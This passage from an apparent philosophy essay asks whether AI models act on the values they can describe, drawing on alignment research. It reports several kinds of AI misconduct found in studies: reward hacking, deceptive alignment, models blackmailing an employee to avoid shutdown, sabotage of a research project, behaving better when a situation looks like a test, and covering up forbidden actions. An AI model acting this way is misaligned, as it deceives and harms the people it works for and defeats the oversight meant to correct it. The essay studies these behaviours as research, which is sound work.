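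Heylighen also thinks that no intelligent system could work with a separate goal that scores every option. If an answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000<sup>500</sup> = 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers. No computer could evaluate them all. People and language models manage because they consider only plausible next steps, and their values help determine what seems plausible. When someone asks an engineer for more paperclips, the idea of using human flesh as a raw material never comes up, so the engineer doesn't need to reject it. Heylighen expects the same of a language model, however intelligent.

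Heylighen is right that no planner can score every possibility, but shortcuts can serve any goal. A chess program ignores most sequences of moves without having any moral values, and the second pump planner could learn to attend to valves and ignore the colour of the pump house. To rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, Heylighen would have to show that only something like human values can pick out what is relevant, and his calculation doesn't show this.

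Human writing contains the values of poisoners as well as doctors. A system that predicts text well must be able to continue a murderer's speech in a crime novel, so learning to predict people's values doesn't settle which values the system will act on. Still, Heylighen may well be right that systems that learn from human texts tend to acquire values along with knowledge. Bostrom could accept this, because he claims only that other combinations of knowledge and values are possible.

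### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Long before today's language models, people argued about whether a machine that understood us could be dangerous. Suppose someone tells a superintelligent machine to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of some pleasure drug while they beg it to stop. Some critics said a machine that misunderstood happiness so badly would be too stupid to threaten anyone.

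Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, replied in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that the machine may fully understand what we meant, but its goal is whatever its programmers wrote into it at the start, before there was a superintelligence to help them. They could add the instruction "once you understand what we really wanted, pursue that instead", but they would have to code this too, and any mistake in it would shape what the machine later pursued.

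MIRI's researchers later compared this with contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023) argued that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, should change this picture. Barnett's argument is about specifying human values in a form that people can use, which is a separate task from understanding them or caring about them. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or accuse MIRI of believing that machines would fail to understand them. A machine that understands our values might still lie about them or say nothing. To specify them, we need a function we can consult to learn how good any outcome is. In the pump example, this would be a reliable last column that anyone could read and connect to a planner's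 score.

Barnett thinks that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, with judgement approaching that of an average person, and that MIRI had expected this to be difficult. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described a scene from the film *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant. Barnett also interprets Bensinger's title differently. In his reading, the genie cares a great deal about the function its programmers gave it and is indifferent only to what they intended. If so, being able to give it a better function would help a lot.

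Soares replied that, as far as he recalled, people had always expected an AI could work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans. He said that "the hard bit is in making it care". He thought most of the problem is how to direct a powerful mind at any chosen goal, and that we learn little about that from GPT-4's good answers. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

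Some of the disagreement was about what "human values" meant. The phrase can mean what people say when asked, which GPT-4 could report well, or what they would want after ideal reflection, which is much harder to find out. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky's own examples didn't require knowing the second. In one of them, a genie grants someone's wish for their mother to be out of a burning building by throwing her out instead of carrying her to safety, and any ordinary person knows what is wrong with that.

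Barnett seems right that specifying values became easier, and Soares seems right that this doesn't make a machine care about them. But Barnett also had some evidence about caring. A year later, he stressed that language models usually do what users want, as well as describing it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he allows that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as a person's would.

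This behaviour is some evidence that human values are among a model's operative goals. But the planner that counts litres would also behave well in a village with a clean well, where everybody wants more water pumped. To tell the two planners apart, we have to see what they do when their scores would lead them to act differently, and researchers have begun to train and test models with this in mind.

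Neither side of this dispute thinks understanding human values is enough to motivate a machine. Barnett thinks ordinary training can produce both understanding and good behaviour, while Soares thinks this will be much harder in more powerful systems. Both could accept the motivation reading.

### Concepts that come before goals

Bensinger had in mind a machine that receives its goal before it comes to understand people. Developers of language models work in roughly the opposite order, first training a model on an enormous amount of human writing and then training it to be helpful and honest. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks this order may matter. He accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thinks the concept is more likely to end up structuring the system's motives if it is there from an early stage.

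Biologists say that natural selection favours "inclusive genetic fitness", which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Human beings had no concept of this until recently, so selection couldn't have made them want it as such.

A strict Humean could agree with Carlsmith. Parents can't bring up a child to care about honesty before the child can tell honesty from lying, but being able to tell them apart doesn't make the child care.

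Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look very strange if we understood them. He doesn't think this makes disaster certain. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make but can be reliable enough for practical use, and strange motives might be good enough in the same way. If a machine tries to reshape the whole world according to its own goals, even a small error in them could be catastrophic. Its motives can be further from ours without causing harm if it only has to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on machines that are smarter than people and have alien motives.

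## Whether AI models act on the goals and values they can describe

We could easily tell the two pump planners apart by reading their scoring rules, but a language model has no such rule written down. Its information and whatever drives its actions are spread across the same billions of numerical weights, so we need a test that doesn't depend on finding a rule.

A goal is operative in a system if changing it, without changing the system's factual beliefs, would change what the system does. If we made the first planner score actions by litres, it would make the same predictions but pump at full speed, so the villagers' satisfaction was one of its operative goals. If we deleted the satisfaction column from the second planner's table, it would pump exactly as before.

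We need the condition about beliefs because new information can also change what a system does, as it did when the second planner learned that the pump would break.

### Shopping lists and inventories

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, draws a similar distinction with a grocery list. She calls the list "descriptive" when we use it as an inventory of what is in the bag, and "directive" when we use it to shop. This is the contrast in direction of fit again, but we can apply it to a machine without first deciding whether the machine has beliefs and desires.

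The same words can appear on both lists, so we can't tell from the words how someone is using them. Similarly, if Anthropic's model Claude can produce the sentence "Claude is honest", we don't yet know whether honesty guides what it does. Millikan thinks some representations are descriptive and directive at once, much like besires. If a model's values are like that, the test will be hard to apply, because we could not change the directive side without changing the descriptive side.

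Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks when a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation of what to do. When a nerve cell in the spine fires, a muscle contracts, but Ward holds that the cell is only a trigger and does not represent the command "contract". A directive representation must be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours. By this standard, a model that has learned to refuse one kind of request may have acquired only a trigger. If honesty is one of the model's goals, it should also act honestly in situations unlike those in its training.

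In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin asks which kinds of training could produce a goal. Butlin compares a program that labels photographs with one that learns to play Atari games. The labelling program guesses, receives the correct label, and adjusts its weights. Its guesses don't affect which photograph comes next. The game player learns by reinforcement, so it receives only a score. It gradually passes credit for a high score back to the earlier moves that made it possible, so it can learn to make a move that gains nothing immediately. Butlin concludes that only the game player has goals, because only its training responds to the consequences of its outputs.

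On this view, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goals, however well it writes about them. But developers usually train their models further with reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't rule out goals in the finished models. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin argues that some systems that learn by reinforcement and search ahead for the consequences of their actions can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

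Butlin's criterion and the test for operative goals can give different results. Suppose engineers train a second program to copy the game player's every move by showing it the correct move each time. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training was of the wrong kind. The result of the test depends only on what would happen now if we changed something in the copy, not on its history. That seems more useful for predicting what a machine will do next.

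### Modelling an objective and adopting it

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied a related distinction to training. They considered a case where training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the objective the developers used to train it.

Training might adjust the system's own goal until it matches the training objective (internalisation), or the system might learn about the objective as one more fact about its surroundings (modelling). A system that only models the objective can still do well in training. Its own goal may be to do whatever the objective turns out to require. Or it may have a different goal and do well only so that its developers will not alter it before they release it, which is called deceptive alignment.

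All these systems could behave alike throughout training. The argument was theoretical and concerned systems that nobody had yet built. Researchers have since tested the simpler question of whether a model that learns a description of a behavior starts to act that way.

### Training on descriptions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) further trained a language model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, such as that it answers in German, without including any examples of its answers. When they had the model reply as that chatbot, it behaved as described. So training on descriptions alone can change what a model does. But this required no new motive, since language models already tend to continue a text in a way that fits the speaker.

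Early in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tried the same approach on conduct that matters more, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the request, as when a model asked to write a working program replaces the tests with ones that always pass. The researchers produced two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude always tries to do what users intend, and the other a world in which Claude is driven to maximise reward. Neither set included examples of reward hacking. The two sets used the relevant vocabulary about equally often, so exposure to the words alone could not explain a difference between the resulting models.

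One of the models, a version of Claude Haiku, hacked in 4.1 per cent of its responses to tasks that tempted it to. The rate rose to 7.2 per cent after it trained on the documents about a reward-driven Claude and fell to 2.9 per cent after it trained on the others. The share of responses in which its written reasoning aimed at getting reward rose from 0.1 per cent to 4.5 per cent with the first set and to 0.3 per cent with the second.

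These effects were modest, and one of the larger models did not hack more after training on the documents that described hacking. When Hu and colleagues added realistic later training, it removed almost all of the worst behaviour and left only weak traces of the rest. They then took models that showed very little reward-seeking after training and trained them in a setting that encouraged hacking. The models that had earlier trained on the reward-driven documents sought reward much more than the others, so a model can pass a test while keeping a tendency that further training easily brings back.

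In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions, one of which serves the AI's own power or survival at people's expense. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the self-serving action, before any training as an assistant.

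| What the model read about AI | Scenarios that the extra documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The extra documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. The right-hand column is an important control, because a model could not do well there by recalling a document about the same scenario. All four models then went through the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the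 ordinary one, so models don't simply take on the behaviour described in their training text.

It is less clear that the experiment measured conduct. Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. Someone who has read many stories about honest butlers will predict that the next butler is honest, even if they are dishonest themselves. Prediction and conduct are harder to separate in a language model, since it acts by producing text and may simply do what it predicts an assistant would do. But choosing "I would not deceive them" from two options is still different from not deceiving anyone during a long task.

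### Blackmail and good advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests that come closer to measuring how models act. Each test gives a model a goal in a fictional situation, where it discovers an unethical way to achieve that goal. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

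Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's model from 2025, misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of cases across three such tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced better transcripts by adding a description to the prompt that told the AI, among other things, that it was "deeply opposed to deception". They removed the description before training. In these transcripts the AI still resisted the temptation, but it also discussed why. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on a larger set of such transcripts reduced it to about 1 per cent.

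The most surprising result came from transcripts in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The AI faces no temptation itself, and it gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. These transcripts worked as well as the larger set about temptation, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent.

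In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are probably the best evidence so far that a value a model can describe has become one of the goals it acts on. Before the training on advice, a model that chose blackmail reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests, admitted that blackmail was ethically questionable, and went ahead. After the training, a model with the same emails and the same assigned goal considered blackmail, rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted being shut down. The model acted differently on the same information about the case, but the test also requires that its other beliefs stay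 fixed, and we can't be sure they did. The training may have changed what the model expects AIs to do in stories of this kind.

Ward's distinction between triggers and representations helps to interpret another finding. The models trained directly on temptations like those in the tests did well on the tests but improved little on separate, broader audits of their behaviour. They seem to have learned how to respond to a certain kind of situation. The model trained on advice did better on the audits too, as we would expect if it had acquired something more like a goal.

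Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, since one of their own methods generalised poorly. But they tested older models, while Lindsey was writing after newer AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. So the work on advice shows that a value can carry over from one kind of situation to a very different one, but it gives us much less reason to expect that this will usually happen.

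### What models say they value and what they choose

Another way to look for the goals a model acts on is to compare its statements with its choices. This is hard because many of the choices in such studies are only answers to imaginary dilemmas.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models were more likely to pick the shorter one if the task was tedious, like putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative, like inventing metaphors. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome and questions that called for an ethical judgement.

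Developers had no obvious reason to want these preferences, and Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found. A model could describe its commitment to honesty perfectly and still steer towards questions where honesty is easy. The study measured only choices, so it does not show that any model's statements were false. But it suggests that the values developers describe to a model leave out some of what guides its choices.

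Studies that compare the values models profess with how they behave often find a gap. Wang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Huang and others in which different models professed nearly identical values but often did not act on them. However, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier research in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers asked about them.

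Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the measured match between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on whether the model can decline to pick a side. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, then ranked the same values by how the models answered 3,000 dilemmas. They scored how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the models had to pick a side every time, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model scored about 0.2. When they let it answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract comparisons, and ignored those answers, its score rose to about 0.7. When they also allowed such answers to the dilemmas, many models' scores fell to zero or below because few definite answers were left to rank.

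So a low score may come from the method rather than from a conflict between what a model says and what it does. Some models may also have no settled order of values. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that an agent must weigh its goals against one another in a fairly stable way, since otherwise one action will undo what another was meant to achieve. If a model weighs truthfulness against privacy differently every time, there may be no fact about which matters more to it. But which value should matter more can also depend on the situation, and people who say so are not usually incoherent.

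### Reaching inside the model

The most direct way to apply the test would be to find a model's internal representation of a goal, change it, and see whether the model's behavior changes. Researchers can already strengthen or suppress some patterns of activity inside a model while it runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done very well in tests of its behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model associated with recognising a situation as a test, and it then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this work strongly influenced him.

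The experiment shows that a model's internal representations can affect what it does. But "this is a test" is much more like a belief than a goal. The researchers changed how the model represented its situation, and its goals could have stayed the same, whereas the test requires changing a goal while beliefs stay the same. To show that honesty influences the model's behavior, they would have to alter its representation of honesty, check that its answers to factual questions stay the same, and find that it deceives people more or less often across many situations.

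### Did the descriptions motivate the models?

The results about blackmail might support May's view that moral beliefs sometimes produce desires. After the model learned why certain things are wrong, it stopped doing them. Explanations changed its conduct more than examples did, and judgements about what other people ought to do carried over to its own case.

Training a model is quite different from telling somebody a fact. It adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce a given text, and the same adjustment can alter both what the model represents and what it tends to do. If a drug made Ana believe that she ought to warn her neighbours and also made her want to, we could not conclude that the belief had produced the desire.

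The descriptions also did not have to be true to influence the models. The documents about reward hacking described two incompatible fictional worlds, and each description tended to move the models towards the conduct in it. So if the descriptions motivated the models, it was not because they stated facts.

A Humean can explain most of these results as an ordinary combination of desire and belief. If a language model has a standing tendency to act as the character it is playing would act, then learning what Claude is like from a document will lead it to act that way when it plays Claude. Similarly, someone who wants to fit in at a new club changes their behaviour on learning its customs, whatever they think of them.

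A finding by Kutasov and colleagues supports this explanation. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage a cancer research project, it did so significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the model had been moved simply by the belief that sabotage is wrong, the name should have made little difference. The explanation can also account for the results of the training on advice, even though those transcripts never described what an AI does when someone threatens to shut it down. The model could have inferred from the careful ethical advice what kind of character the AI was, and therefore how it would behave under threat.

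A better experiment would separate the two explanations by training one model on documents that say deception is wrong but never mention AI, and another on documents that say Claude never deceives anyone but never call deception wrong. If the first model became more honest, whatever name it was given, that would support May's view. A Humean could still say that the model already tended to do what it represents as right, as many Humeans say about Ana.

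### Learning from a prompt

Information in a prompt is much closer to the news about the well. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any disposition the model brings to it already existed.

A description in a prompt can change what a model does. In the blackmail test, the models' instructions gave them the goal of serving American interests, and some models pursued it ruthlessly. The goal was operative in the sense that a different instruction would presumably have led to different conduct. But the instruction had this effect only because developers had trained the models to follow instructions, much as an order works on someone who already wants to do as she is told.

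Describing values to a model seems to affect its choices less than ordering it to follow them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its prompt and gave it the dilemmas again. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. Similar prompts had worked better in earlier research with only three values, so the models may have had trouble applying a long list. Still, an accurate statement of the values they professed was often not enough to make these models act on them.

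The way Kutasov and colleagues made their better transcripts shows how the two kinds of learning differ. Putting a description of a scrupulous AI in the prompt improved what the model wrote, but without further training, the improvement would have disappeared once the description was removed. After training on the improved replies, the model was disposed to behave better even without the description.

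The evidence on plain facts fits the motivation reading. The emails about Kyle led to blackmail or to acceptance depending on how the model had been shaped before it read them. It is still unclear whether an evaluative belief could motivate a model without an earlier disposition, because nobody has yet trained such a belief into a model without risking training in the disposition too.

### Asking a model about its values

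If representing a value were enough to motivate a model, interviewing the model would be a good way to check it. We could ask it what honesty requires and why it matters, and trust the model if it answered well.

Kutasov and colleagues found that, among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. This seems to support the view that knowing the constitution improves conduct, but the models had all learned from the same kind of documents and then had similar further training, so one cause could have improved both. A model trained only to pass an exam on the constitution would recall the text just as well, but we would have no reason to expect the same conduct from it.

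If a model needs training to act on the values it can describe, its answers are good evidence of its conduct only where the same training shaped both. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat during training and became misaligned more generally. Standard corrective training made it appear aligned in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. Interviewing the model would probably not have revealed the problem.

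Models trained on the constitution answered differently when researchers asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think". A model can answer the first question from its knowledge of a character without sharing that character's values. The second question is a better test of the model's own values, but a model can also learn what to say in response to it.

A more informative test would be to ask a model what it would do in a particular situation and then put it in that situation. If its predictions were right across many kinds of task, including some where honesty put it at a disadvantage, we would have a reason to believe what it says about its values. This would still not be conclusive if the model could recognise the tests. Reading its written reasoning may not help much either, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than its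 predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
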